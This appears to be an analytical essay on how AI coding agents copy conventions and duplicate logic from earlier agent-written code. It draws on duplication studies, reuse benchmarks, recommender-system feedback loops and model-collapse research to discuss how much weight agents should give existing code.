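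Xia and Miller's study comes closest in length, but it tracked whether individual lines survived. If an agent copied a line into ten new files, their method would count ten new lines without linking them to the original. They also found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a bug fix or other correction were about 8% higher. Copied flaws could explain part of this, but so could agents making more mistakes or projects adopting agents during a hectic period of development.

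*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) counted 484,366 problems that AI-written commits introduced across 3,946 repositories, most of them minor, such as unused arguments. Many of these could have become precedents, but the count doesn't show how many did.

In experiments where agents do several tasks in a row, early errors affect later tasks. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents completed 70.2% of stages that followed a successful stage and 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. Inherited defects contributed to 72.9% of the failed later stages. But a defect left in the program can make a later stage fail even if the agent never copies it.

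To observe a convention loop directly, researchers would need to record which files each agent read before it wrote new code. They would also need to run the same task without the earlier examples, because agents that share a default would often write matching code anyway. A non-default choice would be the easiest to trace. If one agent wrapped a response for an unusual reason, and later agents wrapped theirs only when they could see the first agent's file, copying would be the likely explanation.

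## Whether AI is making code more repetitive

If agents often copy what they find, repositories should accumulate duplication, meaning the same logic in several places. Researchers can count duplicates without knowing which files an agent read, so there is far more evidence on duplication than on convention loops. The results conflict, partly because the studies count different things.

### Copied lines, near-copies and rewritten logic

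The invented company's `total_with_tax` function returns `cents + cents * 20 // 100`, which wrongly rounds the tax down. Suppose an agent is adding a page of price quotes and needs the same total. It could call this function, or it could repeat the calculation in one of these ways:

- An exact copy has the same text, apart from spacing and comments. Researchers call this a Type-1 clone.
- A near-copy has different names (Type-2) or a few added, removed or changed lines (Type-3).
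- A Type-4 clone is separately written code that does the same job.

A Type-4 clone might look like this:

```
def quote_total(price):
    tax = price // 5
    return price + tax
```

The two functions share hardly any text, but they return the same total for every price, including the same wrong total for $9.99. A developer may correct the first without knowing that the second exists, and the company would then quote $11.98 and charge $11.99.

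Some duplication is sensible. If quotes and invoices might one day need different tax rules, two separate functions are easier to change than one shared function, even if both do the same thing today.

Tools that compare text find exact copies easily and many near-copies, but they usually miss Type-4 clones.

### The rise in copied lines

The most widely quoted figures come from GitClear, a company that sells code analytics. It sorts changed lines into categories such as added, copied and moved. It treats moved lines as a sign of reuse, since developers often move code to where several parts of a program can use it.

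GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covers 211 million lines changed between January 2020 and December 2024. They came from private repositories and 25 large open-source projects, according to the software-engineering site LeadDev. For its newest report, GitClear worked with another company, GitKraken, and analysed 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes the results. The figures in circulation don't all agree:

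| Period | Copied code | Moved code | Where the figures appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 to 2024 | From 8.3% to 12.3% of changes | From about 25% to under 10% | A blog post by Maric (2026) |
| 2021 to 2025 | From 8% to 18% of changes | From 25% to under 10% | GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* |
| Probably 2023 to 2026 | Up 81% | Down 70% | LeadDev |

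The first two rows describe the same 2025 report. Its data end in December 2024, but it includes projections for 2025, so the 18% may be a projection and 12.3% is the safer figure. GitClear also advertises "4x more code cloning", and LeadDev mentions an eightfold rise in repeated blocks of five or more lines. Such blocks can multiply from a low starting point while the share of copied lines grows by only half.

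The 2026 report also counts repeats of at least five consecutive meaningful lines. LeadDev compares its results with "pre-AI" levels but doesn't name the year. It is probably 2023, because the data start then and LeadDev dates the fall in another measure from that year. Many developers were already using ChatGPT and Copilot in 2023, so "pre-AI" would be a strange label for it. Harding (2024), an earlier report in the series, used 2021 as its pre-AI baseline. The 81% can't be added to the earlier rise, because the two periods probably overlap.

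New commits in the 2026 report also contained 35% fewer calls to other functions, which fits the idea that AI tools write new versions of code instead of using what exists. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, warns of ending up with "five different implementations of the same thing". However, GitClear's count of repeated lines would miss these implementations if they were worded differently.

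A trend over time doesn't show that AI caused the change, because the mix of projects, languages and developers may have changed too. The share of moved lines was also falling before most coding agents came out. Bowley notes in *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact* that it fell by 44% in 2024, to under 10%. This implies that it was at most about 18% in 2023, already well below the 25% of 2021.

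AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of all commits in the 2026 report. To account for the whole 81% rise, they would have to repeat code at roughly 4.2 times the old rate, assuming that the rise is per changed line, all commits are the same size, and the other commits repeat code as often as before. If AI-assisted commits were nearly three times as large as the others, as the median Claude Code commit was in the sample collected by Horikawa and colleagues, 2.7 times would be enough. That is possible, but unrecorded AI use or more copying by people could also explain part of the rise.

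GitClear has a commercial interest in the problem, and in *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* it offers to produce the same kind of data for readers' own teams. But it also publishes results that aren't alarming. Harding told LeadDev he was encouraged that duplication hadn't increased as much recently. GitClear found that heavy AI users wrote 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, though it attributes part of that gap to who chooses to use AI. Who chooses to use AI may affect its duplication figures too.

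Comparing projects that adopt an AI tool with similar ones that don't would be better evidence than a trend. Bowley's *AI Is still making code worse* discusses a Carnegie Mellon University study from the period when Cursor adoption was climbing quickly. Bowley sees broadly the same pattern as in GitClear's figures for 2024, despite better models. But this comment is about code quality in general, so it is only indirect evidence on whether projects that adopted Cursor became more repetitive.

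### Why AI-labelled code can contain fewer copies

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found more duplication in human-written code than in AI-written code from the same projects. Duplicates made up 27.57% of the human lines and 14.29% of the AI lines. Copies in different files accounted for the gap (26.62% of human lines and 13.22% of AI lines).

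If all AI-written code were like this sample, projects should have become less repetitive as its share grew. Mao and colleagues are therefore probably looking at a different kind of AI use from GitClear, as their search method also suggests. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", then took the function or file that each comment seemed to describe. Manual checks confirmed 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files, so the labels are fairly reliable.

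But developers who credit a chatbot in a comment have often asked it for something self-contained that the project didn't already have. Most of the code in the sample came from general-purpose models, mainly ChatGPT. A chatbot in a browser can't copy from a repository unless someone pastes in the code, whereas a coding agent that reads the tasks file before it writes the projects file can copy what it has read.

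The researchers took the human-written code from before each project's first known AI-involved commit, when the project was already mature and stable in size, and matched it to the AI code by language, folder and length. Using code from before that commit makes it less likely that AI wrote some of the "human" code. But the human code is also older, so other developers may have had more time to copy it. The comparison also can't show how people write now that they work alongside agents.

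The researchers compared each piece of AI code with up to two pieces of human code, and two files from the same folder might well resemble each other. When they repeated the analysis with only one human piece for each AI piece, the human code still had more duplication across files.

They used jscpd, a tool that looks for copied text. If people tend to paste an existing function where a chatbot writes a new version, the chatbot's code will look less repetitive, even though both leave the project with two versions of the function. Mao and colleagues describe the higher figure for human code as more reuse, while GitClear treats copied lines as a failure to reuse code. Pasting reuses somebody's work, but a developer can fix a bug in one place only if the code calls the original function.

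### Similar functions and reviewers' reactions

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tried to detect Type-4 clones. They used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers that represents what the code does. For every new function in a pull request, they found the existing function with the most similar numbers. The pull request's redundancy score was the highest similarity among these matches. They excluded functions that their tool identified as only moved or renamed.

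In 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project, the average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people. (A score of 0.29 doesn't mean that 29% of the code was redundant.) The gap suggests that agents add more code resembling what is already there, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Similar code isn't always redundant. The invented company's functions for listing tasks and projects would match closely, but the company needs both lists. An agent that follows a project's conventions faithfully could get a high score for doing so.
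- A pull request with many new functions has more chances of a close match, so the score may partly reflect how many functions agents add.
- The result comes from one project.

Huang and colleagues also studied reviewers' reactions to 3,858 pull requests from Python projects with more than 500 stars, using a program to classify the emotions in people's comments. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on human ones, which more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers conclude that reviewers miss the redundancy in AI code because the code looks plausible.

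That may be true, but the comparison doesn't test it. The researchers didn't report whether reviewers were less pleased with the more redundant pull requests. People may also be less inclined to get angry at a program than at a colleague.

A simpler reason to expect reviewers to miss duplicates is that the original usually isn't in the diff. To object to `quote_total`, a reviewer at the invented company would have to remember `total_with_tax`, which is in a file the pull request doesn't touch. So if both functions end up in the shared code, a later agent shouldn't conclude that the team wanted both.

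### What agents do with functions they wrote earlier

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested reuse under controlled conditions. Its benchmark, RepoReuse, contains 75 chains of five tasks each, across five Python libraries. Each task asks for a new file with about three functions. A new agent session handles each task, and everything earlier sessions wrote stays in the repository.

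The researchers built the tasks so that a good solution would naturally call existing functions. From the second task on, the reference solution calls an average of 1.9 functions from the original library and 2.4 from earlier tasks. The request lists the names and purposes of the agent's earlier functions and encourages the agent to reuse them, but it doesn't name the useful functions in the original library.

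Four models ran in two harnesses, which gave 3,000 tasks in all. The averages were:

| Measure | Early in the chain | Fifth task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant library functions that the agent opened | 83.6% (first task) | 35.4% |
| Relevant functions of its own that the agent called | 83.9% (second task) | 69.1% |
| Chains with reimplemented logic so far | 13.8% (first task) | 50.8% |

In every combination of model and harness, agents opened at least 98.9% of the relevant functions they had written earlier (opening a single line counted), but called only 67.0% to 86.4% of them. Agents could have missed the library functions because they stopped looking for them, but that doesn't explain why they bypassed their own functions.

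In one chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that subtracts each group's average from the values in the group. The next task, which listed the function, was to summarize values adjusted this way. The agent read all of the function's code, then wrote the grouping and subtraction from scratch. Its solution took 262 lines, compared with 68 for the reference solution, and passed all ten tests.

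The researchers counted new code as reimplementing an existing function if it called at least 80% of the functions that the existing one calls, but not the existing one itself. They applied this test only to functions that call at least three others. The test catches some near-copies and some Type-4 clones, but it would miss `quote_total` because `total_with_tax` doesn't call any other function.

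The benchmark may also make agents look somewhat worse than they are. The reference solution is only one way to do each task, and an agent can have good reasons for choosing another. The agents were also told not to modify existing files, so if an earlier function nearly fitted the new task, they couldn't generalize it or move part of it into a shared helper, as a careful developer might.

### Why agents match a file's style without calling its functions

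An agent needs only an example in its context to copy a file's style, but to call a function it has to know that the function exists, check that it gives the right result for the new inputs, and import it. If the function almost fits, the agent may have to change it, which could break other code that uses it. Writing a new version avoids that risk, and the tests for the current task will pass either way.

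Matching a file closely can cause duplication. Suppose the invented company's tasks file contains eight lines that remove deleted items and sort the rest by date. The agent that writes the projects list uses the tasks file as a template, so it keeps the same order of steps, style of names and bare list, and repeats the eight lines with "task" changed to "project". A reviewer could fairly say that the new file follows the project's conventions. To avoid the near-copy, the agent would have to move the eight lines into a shared function and edit the tasks file, which nobody asked it to do.

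Another test by Ma and colleagues fits this explanation. They ran Qwen3.7-plus in one harness, OpenCode, and varied what they told the model in the request about earlier work, while keeping the earlier code in the repository every time.

| What the request included | Relevant functions of its own that the agent called | Chains with reimplemented logic by the fifth task | Tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
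| Nothing about earlier work | 30.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| A list of earlier functions and what they do | 67.8% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| The full code of earlier files | 29.2% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

Giving the agent all of its earlier code helped no more than telling it nothing. Perhaps the model used the full code as a template and the list as a set of functions it could call. All three versions contained a general instruction to reuse existing modules where it made sense, but the list, unlike the full code, also came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which could explain part of the difference.

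But with the list, the agent opened about half as many files and called fewer of the relevant library functions (50.5%, compared with 58.9% when the request included nothing about earlier work). A team that lists some of its functions in an instruction file might therefore get more reuse of those functions and less of the others.

All three versions passed nearly the same share of tests, so a team that looked only at test results wouldn't notice any of this.

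### Whether repetition leads to more repetition

Duplication can build up without a convention loop. An agent might duplicate logic at the same rate no matter how repetitive the existing code is. In a loop, duplicates already in the repository would make the agent more likely to add another.

The rise from 13.8% to 50.8% in RepoReuse may not reflect a feedback loop, because the measure is cumulative. Once a chain contains reimplemented logic, it counts for all later tasks. If each task had a constant and independent 13.8% chance of adding some, 52% of chains would contain it after five tasks, close to the observed 50.8%. The comparison is imperfect because agents had no functions of their own to reimplement in the first task. They had more opportunities later, so a constant tendency could have produced an even steeper rise.

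The fall in calls to the agent's own functions, from 83.9% to 69.1%, is better evidence that something changes over the chain of tasks. A loop could explain the fall, but so could simpler causes. By the fifth task the agent has about twelve earlier functions to choose from instead of three, and the later tasks may combine them in less obvious ways.

SlopCodeBench, the benchmark in which Orlanski and colleagues had agents extend their own programs in stages, raises the same issue over more stages. It has 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. The researchers measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 rules for wasteful code. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the runs. Duplication grew by 96% and the density of rule-matching lines by only 0.3%, so repetition accounted for nearly all of the rise.

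Verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' programs over all stages, compared with 0.19 in the latest versions of 473 open-source repositories. Some of this gap may come from the rules, because the researchers based them partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write. Among the 321 repositories with enough commits before and after January 2024, the median repository's verbosity rose by only 0.002. GitClear's trend can still be right, because GitClear measures changes to code, while this comparison covers whole codebases, where most of the code may be old.

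A constant tendency to ignore existing code could also explain the growth in repetition in SlopCodeBench. Each program starts empty, so the agent has little code to repeat at first and more as the program grows.

One result counts somewhat against a loop in which duplicates lead to more duplicates. The prompt that listed bad habits to avoid lowered verbosity by 27.5% to 35.6% in three GPT models. If there were such a loop, the prompt should also have slowed the code's decline over the stages, but on average it didn't. GPT-5.4 was an exception, and its code improved over the stages with this prompt. The test is indirect because the prompt was there at every stage and may have affected the later work in other ways.

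A direct test would take an agent's half-finished program and make two versions that do the same thing, one with the agent's duplicates left in and one with them merged into shared functions. Agents would then add the same feature to both. If they repeated more logic in the first version, the existing duplicates would be the likely cause. SlopCodeBench and RepoReuse can't show whether this happens, because they always pass on whatever the agent wrote before.

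Until someone runs such a test, a constant tendency to rewrite logic explains most of these results. That tendency can still mislead later agents. If five separately written tax calculations all round down, rounding down looks like a rule, even when the company's contracts require something else.

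## What recommender systems and model collapse do and do not explain

Convention loops resemble two better-studied feedback loops. Recommender systems, which pick the films, songs or products that a website shows, learn from people's clicks on earlier recommendations. Generative models can learn from text or images that earlier models produced, and they sometimes get worse as a result, a decline that researchers call model collapse.

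| | Recommender system | Model collapse | Convention loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | The items it shows | Generated text or images | The code an agent proposes |
| Selection | A click | Often none, sometimes a filter | Tests and a merge |
| How the output affects the next round | Training on clicks | Training on generated data | An agent reads the merged files |
| Typical mistake | Taking exposure for liking | Losing rare patterns and adding errors | Taking a default for a preference |

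Recommender systems are a closer comparison for these coding agents than model collapse is, because a recommender can also mistake the effects of its own choices for what people want. Research on model collapse is more useful for understanding how flaws build up and which ones a filter can remove.

### Clicks depend on what people saw

Suppose a music site shows one of two songs on each visit, and visitors like both equally. Over 1,000 visits, it shows song A 900 times and song B 100 times. Visitors click on either song 10% of the time, so A gets 90 clicks and B gets 10.

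If song A is shown 900 times and clicked 90 times, and song B is shown 100 times and clicked 10 times, a system that only counted clicks would rate A nine times as popular as B. Dividing clicks by the number of times each song appeared fixes this, since both rates are 10%.

Without the correction, the mistake can sustain itself. If the site divides the next 1,000 visits in proportion to clicks, A gets about 900 of them again and the imbalance persists. If it always shows the song with more clicks, A gets all 1,000 and the site collects no more data about B.

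Researchers often apply the correction by dividing each click by the probability that the site would show that item. A click on A then counts as 1.11 and a click on B as 10, so each song has a total of 100. The estimate for B is less reliable because it is based on only ten clicks, and four extra clicks by chance would raise its total to 140. The method also requires researchers to know how often the site shows each item, and the site must show every item at least some of the time.

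### What repeated training does to people's choices

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items appeared, and each user chose one they hadn't used before, based on its rank in the recommendations and an imperfect estimate of its value. The researchers compared four ordinary kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system given how much each user would benefit from each item.

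A recommender trained only once briefly made similar users' choices a little more alike than the ideal system did. When retrained at every step on all the earlier data, all four kinds of recommender made choices more alike than the ideal system did, and this effect grew with further rounds without a matching gain for users. Users who benefited less tended to make choices closer to those of their nearest neighbour. In a preliminary test, weighting the data made users better off and their choices more varied. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating the social effects of recommenders, later included a version of this simulation.

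Because tastes are fixed in this model, the loop changes only what people choose and what the system learns about them. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let tastes change too. In their main example, a user's interest in an item rises after a click and falls if the user sees the item without clicking. Higher interest makes the next click more likely, so interest can keep rising or keep falling. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, if the system keeps showing a user an item forever, the user's interest in it will eventually move arbitrarily far from where it started.

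They also simulated five recommenders choosing from 100 items, five at a time. With every recommender except the random one, recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that repeated exposure reinforced most. The best remedies were continual random exploration and a pool of new items that grew at least in proportion to time. But adding a little randomness to a recommender that had access to the user's interests sped up the narrowing, because it helped the system find the items with the strongest reinforcement.

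These results depend on the assumptions that there is one user and that items are independent, and the simulation also assumes that interests keep growing more extreme. Real interests are hard to observe. Jiang and colleagues cite mixed evidence from real services, including a Facebook study in which people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) treats their theory as making such loops plausible, which seems about right.

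### Why reweighting merges can't recover a missing choice

When a coding agent proposes code, it is like a recommender system showing an item, and when a reviewer merges the code, it is like a user clicking on the item. Suppose agents at many companies propose 1,000 new lists, 900 bare and 100 wrapped, and reviewers merge 90% of each kind. The merged code then contains 810 bare lists and 90 wrapped ones. Counting the merged lists would suggest a strong preference for bare lists, but dividing each count by the number proposed would show no difference.

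The correction fails if agents never propose the alternative. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents with nothing to copy never wrapped a response. If all 1,000 proposals are bare lists and reviewers merge 900, the merge rate is 90% for bare lists and undefined (0/0) for wrapped ones. The data would be the same whether reviewers would have merged nearly every wrapped list or hardly any, so the later agent can't recover a preference for wrapped lists by reweighting the merges.

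Better records would help a little. Chaney and colleagues advise companies to log information about the recommender in use along with people's behaviour. A similar log for a coding agent could show that reviewers were never offered a wrapped list. That would stop a later agent from treating 900 merges as evidence of what reviewers prefer, but the log couldn't show what they would have chosen if they had been offered both options.

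Recommenders can get the missing evidence by occasionally showing items they wouldn't normally pick. This does little harm when the worst outcome is a film that nobody clicks on. If a coding agent chose formats at random, the company's phone app would have to handle both. Showing a developer both formats in a plan would create less work, and the developer's choice would resemble a click more closely than a merge does, because the developer would see both options.

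Even if agents propose both formats, equal merge rates of 90% could mean either that reviewers like the formats equally or that nobody looked at them. Dividing merges by proposals corrects for how often agents offered each format, but not for how closely people looked.

The harm is also different. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, greater similarity is harmful when it pushes people away from what suits them, but similar code within a single project is usually an advantage. The simulation is more comparable to what happens across projects. If ten companies with different needs all get bare lists because their agents share a default, the companies that need something else are worse off, even though each repository looks consistent.

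The warning about evaluation from recommender research applies to coding agents more directly. Data collected while one recommender is running favours similar recommenders in later tests. Similarly, a benchmark that scores agents on how closely they match merged code would favour agents that share the defaults of the agents that wrote that code.

Jiang and colleagues' version also raises the possibility that developers who see bare lists every day will come to prefer them. A later agent that inferred this preference would then be right, even though the first agent had no basis for its choice. Nobody seems to have tested whether coding agents change developers' tastes in this way.

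### How model collapse happens

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes collapse as a process in which the output of one generation of models contaminates the training data of the next. Models lose information about rare cases in early collapse. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

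The main cause of model collapse is limited sampling. If 2% of the original examples contain some pattern, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. A model trained only on a sample without the pattern can't learn it or pass it on. The model may also be unable to represent the data accurately, or training may produce a poor fit, and these errors can also accumulate from one model to the next.

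A bell curve shows how variety can shrink. Draw 100 numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from that one, and repeat. Suppose each fit estimates the variance, a measure of spread, as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This slightly underestimates the spread, because the sample's mean lies closer to its own numbers than the true mean does. On average, each new variance is 99% of the last one, so after 100 rounds:

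expected variance = 0.99¹⁰⁰ × original variance ≈ 37% of the original

This figure depends on how the fit estimates the variance. Dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that, even with this correction, the variance in any one run shrinks to zero with probability 1. In a typical run, the variance falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds, but it grows in a few runs, which keeps the average constant.

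They also further trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text produced by the one before. When the later rounds included none of the original text, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 20 to 28. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

Even without original data, collapse can be slow. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed that the number of rounds before the spread of a bell curve collapses is roughly proportional to the number of samples in each round. In a simple model of word frequencies, a word that appears 500 times in the original data has at least a 99% chance of surviving 100 rounds. These are toy models, and the result assumes that each new model fits its data about as well as possible.

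### Whether collapse is inevitable

Much depends on whether new data replace the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each round with adding new data to everything so far. In a simple linear model, if the error after the first round is c, then after n rounds:

error when replacing data = c × n

error when keeping all data = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

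The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Rounds | Error when replacing data | Error when keeping all data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00c | 1.00c |
| 10 | 10.00c | 1.55c |
| 100 | 100.00c | 1.63c |

Keeping the earlier data helps because the batch from round n is only 1/n of the total, so each new batch's random errors have less influence. Small language models trained on children's stories showed a similar pattern. Their error rose when the researchers replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when they kept it. Image models' error still rose slowly when the researchers kept all the data, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

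Generated data can do harm even when the error is limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that keeping all the generated data can still leave a worse final model than training on real data alone.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 publications. In one experiment with an image model, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most severe predictions rely on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Schaeffer is an author of both papers that defend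 keeping earlier data, so the two papers aren't independent. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several works in which keeping earlier data kept the error bounded.

More recent work mostly looks for ways to manage the problem. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. During training, the method in *ForTIFAI* (2025) skips words that the model already predicts with high confidence, on the theory that a machine probably wrote them. Models trained this way could take in over 2.3 times as much generated data before collapse began. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes watermarking generated text and using detectors to give it less weight. Detectors would be harder to rely on for code, because they did badly on files that mix human and AI lines.

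### Why tests remove bugs but not defaults

Code models can also get worse when they train on their own output. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) retrained a model on generated code for ten generations and found signs that errors accumulated, including increasingly variable perplexity. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested whether review prevents this. In each round, a model generated programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model further on those. They compared three arrangements:

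- With no review, the model trained on whatever it had produced.
- With outside checks, programs had to compile or meet fixed quality rules. These checks stood in for human review, but no people took part.
- With self-review, the model judged its own code.

Under every arrangement, the models did worse on programming problems than they had at the start. Outside checks kept the programs valid and sometimes slowed the decline, but the programs still drifted away from what the tasks required. In the clearest failure of self-review, the model's approval scores rose while its programs got worse. The main experiments used SantaCoder, a small model from 2023, and current models might decline less.

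Song and colleagues describe review as a way of reweighting what the model produces:

share after review = share before review × chance of acceptance, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1

This explains why tests can keep a codebase working without bringing it closer to what the team wants. Suppose an agent writes 100 changes that return lists. Of these, 20 have bugs and 90 return bare lists, with bugs equally common in both formats. Every correct change passes the tests, and so does a tenth of the buggy ones. Of the 82 changes that pass, 2 have bugs, so the buggy share falls from 20% to 2.4%. The share of bare lists stays at 90% because both formats are equally likely to pass.

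An AI reviewer with the same default wouldn't change that share either, because it would have accepted bare lists from the beginning. Song and colleagues observed a slightly different failure, in which each round of training changed the reviewer and made it worse. Merging a bare list doesn't retrain the reviewing model.

### How learning from context differs from training

A convention loop doesn't need training. In Zhu and colleagues' trials, the same models wrote different code depending on which files were in the repository. An agent can copy a list the day someone merges it, but a new pattern enters a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) only when a company trains or updates the model, which may take months.

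A coding agent's copying of earlier code is also easier to reverse than model collapse. A model that has collapsed no longer produces the lost patterns, and restoring them takes new training with suitable data. An agent that copies bare lists can still write wrapped ones if someone converts the existing lists or adds a written rule.

Generated code is also harder to undo in a codebase than generated text is in training data. Deleting a generated story from a training set breaks nothing, but changing a list in a codebase can break a phone app that uses it. The agent's behaviour may therefore be easy to correct even when the code it has already written is not.

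Repositories keep a lot of old code, which might seem to meet Gerstgrasser and colleagues' condition for avoiding collapse. There are a few reasons why this offers less protection than in their experiments:

- Their original data contained the information that the models needed to learn. The invented company's first list was an agent's default, so keeping it forever preserves no information about what the team wants.
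- In the linear model, each round adds new random errors, which partly cancel out. A shared default is the same choice every time, so a hundred bare lists don't average out to anything else.
- Agents mostly follow the closest files, and wrapped lists lost their majority in the earlier estimate even though nobody deleted any.
- The project's history keeps every version of a file, but an agent normally reads only the current one. When someone rewrites a file, the new version replaces the old one for most purposes.

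If people deliberately chose the first 20 lists in an older project, those files could still help keep later agents close to what people want, provided that the agents read them and can tell that people made the choice.

A convention loop can also leave a project tidy and working, without the visible decline that the word "collapse" suggests. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a theoretical model in which successive learners train on generated data and settle on a stable, structured set of examples. Ten matching bare lists resemble that outcome more than the increasingly garbled text in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment.

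### When merged code becomes training data

The two kinds of loop can combine when AI companies train new models on public repositories. Song and colleagues warn that this could put AI-written code into the training data of later models. If that data contained mostly bare lists, a new model might be even more likely to write them. A company that had never used an agent would then start with the same default, and editing one repository wouldn't change the model's default.

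There isn't much evidence yet on how strong this effect is. Experiments on repeated training use small models and usually train each one almost entirely on generated data, whereas commercial models also train on years of human-written code. The shared defaults that Zhu and colleagues found aren't clear evidence of the effect either, because a model trained only on human code might also have written each detail in the most direct way.

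## How much weight an agent should give to its predecessors' work

An agent can't change what its model learned in training, but it has to decide how much weight to give the existing code it reads. It could follow that code whoever wrote it, discount code it knows AI wrote, give more weight to code that shows signs of a human decision, or ask a person when the choice matters.

### The case for each approach

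The main reasons for following existing code, compatibility and consistency, don't depend on who wrote it. Existing code can also meet a requirement that the request doesn't mention. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the pieces a language model reads. Tiktoken's code repairs text that the encoder would otherwise reject, and a comment explains how. An agent added a second way to encode text without the repair, yet its work passed all 18 tests for the task.

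Giving less weight to AI-written code keeps an agent from mistaking an earlier agent's default, or copies of it, for the team's preference. The agent can do this without being certain who wrote a file, by discounting the file in proportion to the chance that AI wrote it.

Whether a person chose the format is a better test than who typed the code. By this test, a file written by an agent is evidence of what people want if a developer dictated its format, but code that a person typed isn't if they only copied the format.

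Asking a person is the only approach that can produce information the repository doesn't contain. Nobody at the invented company had chosen a format, so even a perfect search of its files and history would have found no decision. If an agent had asked, someone would have had to choose a format while it was still easy to change, and later agents could have read the answer.

### Four hard cases

Four more invented cases show where these approaches differ:

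- **Outside clients:** A partner's program reads the tasks list in its bare form. A developer asks an agent to add a total count, which a bare list has no place for.
- **Forty copies:** Forty functions retry a failed call up to five times, and nobody has recorded why. An agent has to write a function that charges a customer's card.
- **A human accident:** In 2019, a developer meant to sort invoices by issue date but picked the date of the last edit from a menu of suggestions. An agent has to add a list of receipts.
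- **An edited choice:** An agent wrote a bare list of tasks with the oldest first. A developer later put the newest first and left the list bare. Another agent has to add a list of comments.

| Case | Follow existing code | Discount AI-written code | Look for a human decision | Ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside clients | Keeps the list bare and puts the count elsewhere | Learns little about the team's taste, but still has to keep the format | May find the agreement with the partner | Finds out where the team wants the count |
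| Forty copies | Adds the retries to the payment | Treats the copies as roughly one choice | Finds no reason that would cover payments | Finds out what to do when a charge fails |
| A human accident | Sorts receipts by the wrong date | Does the same, with more confidence | Finds a human author but no decision about the date | Finds out which date the team meant |
| An edited choice | Copies the order and the format | May ignore the developer's edit if the whole file carries an AI marker | Gives the order a lot of weight and the format a little | Confirms the order and settles the format |

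The payment function is the clearest case against simply following the existing code. A charge can go through even if the reply is lost, and a retry could then charge the customer twice. The forty existing functions may be sound, because repeating a database query usually does no harm, but they aren't evidence that the same pattern suits other kinds of call.

The wrong date is the clearest case against judging code by its author. Human authorship is useful evidence only because people usually know something about what their team wants, but here the developer used the wrong date by accident, so the code doesn't reflect that knowledge. If the original issue asked for "newest invoices first", an agent that read it could see that the code does something else.

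In the last case, the developer's edit is also evidence about the format they left alone. Suppose a developer who changes the order has a 90% chance of noticing that the list is bare, and half of those who notice and dislike it would change it. A developer would then change an unwanted format 45% of the time. Since this one left it alone, the probability that the team wants bare lists rises from the earlier estimate of 59% to 72%.

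Keeping the partner's program working takes priority over all of this. Even if an agent has no evidence that anyone prefers bare lists, it still isn't allowed to break a program that reads them.

An agent should probably write code that fits what is already there, unless the existing code has a flaw or the new task differs in a way that matters. But it shouldn't describe a pattern in that code as the team's preference without some sign that a person chose it. When a mistake would be serious, it should look for such a sign, and ask if it finds none.

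### Missing records and inconsistent code

An agent often can't tell who wrote the code, since much of it is unmarked and many files have mixed authorship, but this usually has little effect on the code it writes next. Whether the probability that the team wants bare lists is 50%, 61% or 82%, the agent will normally make the next list bare for consistency. A better guess about the author would mainly change what the agent says about its choice and whether it asks.

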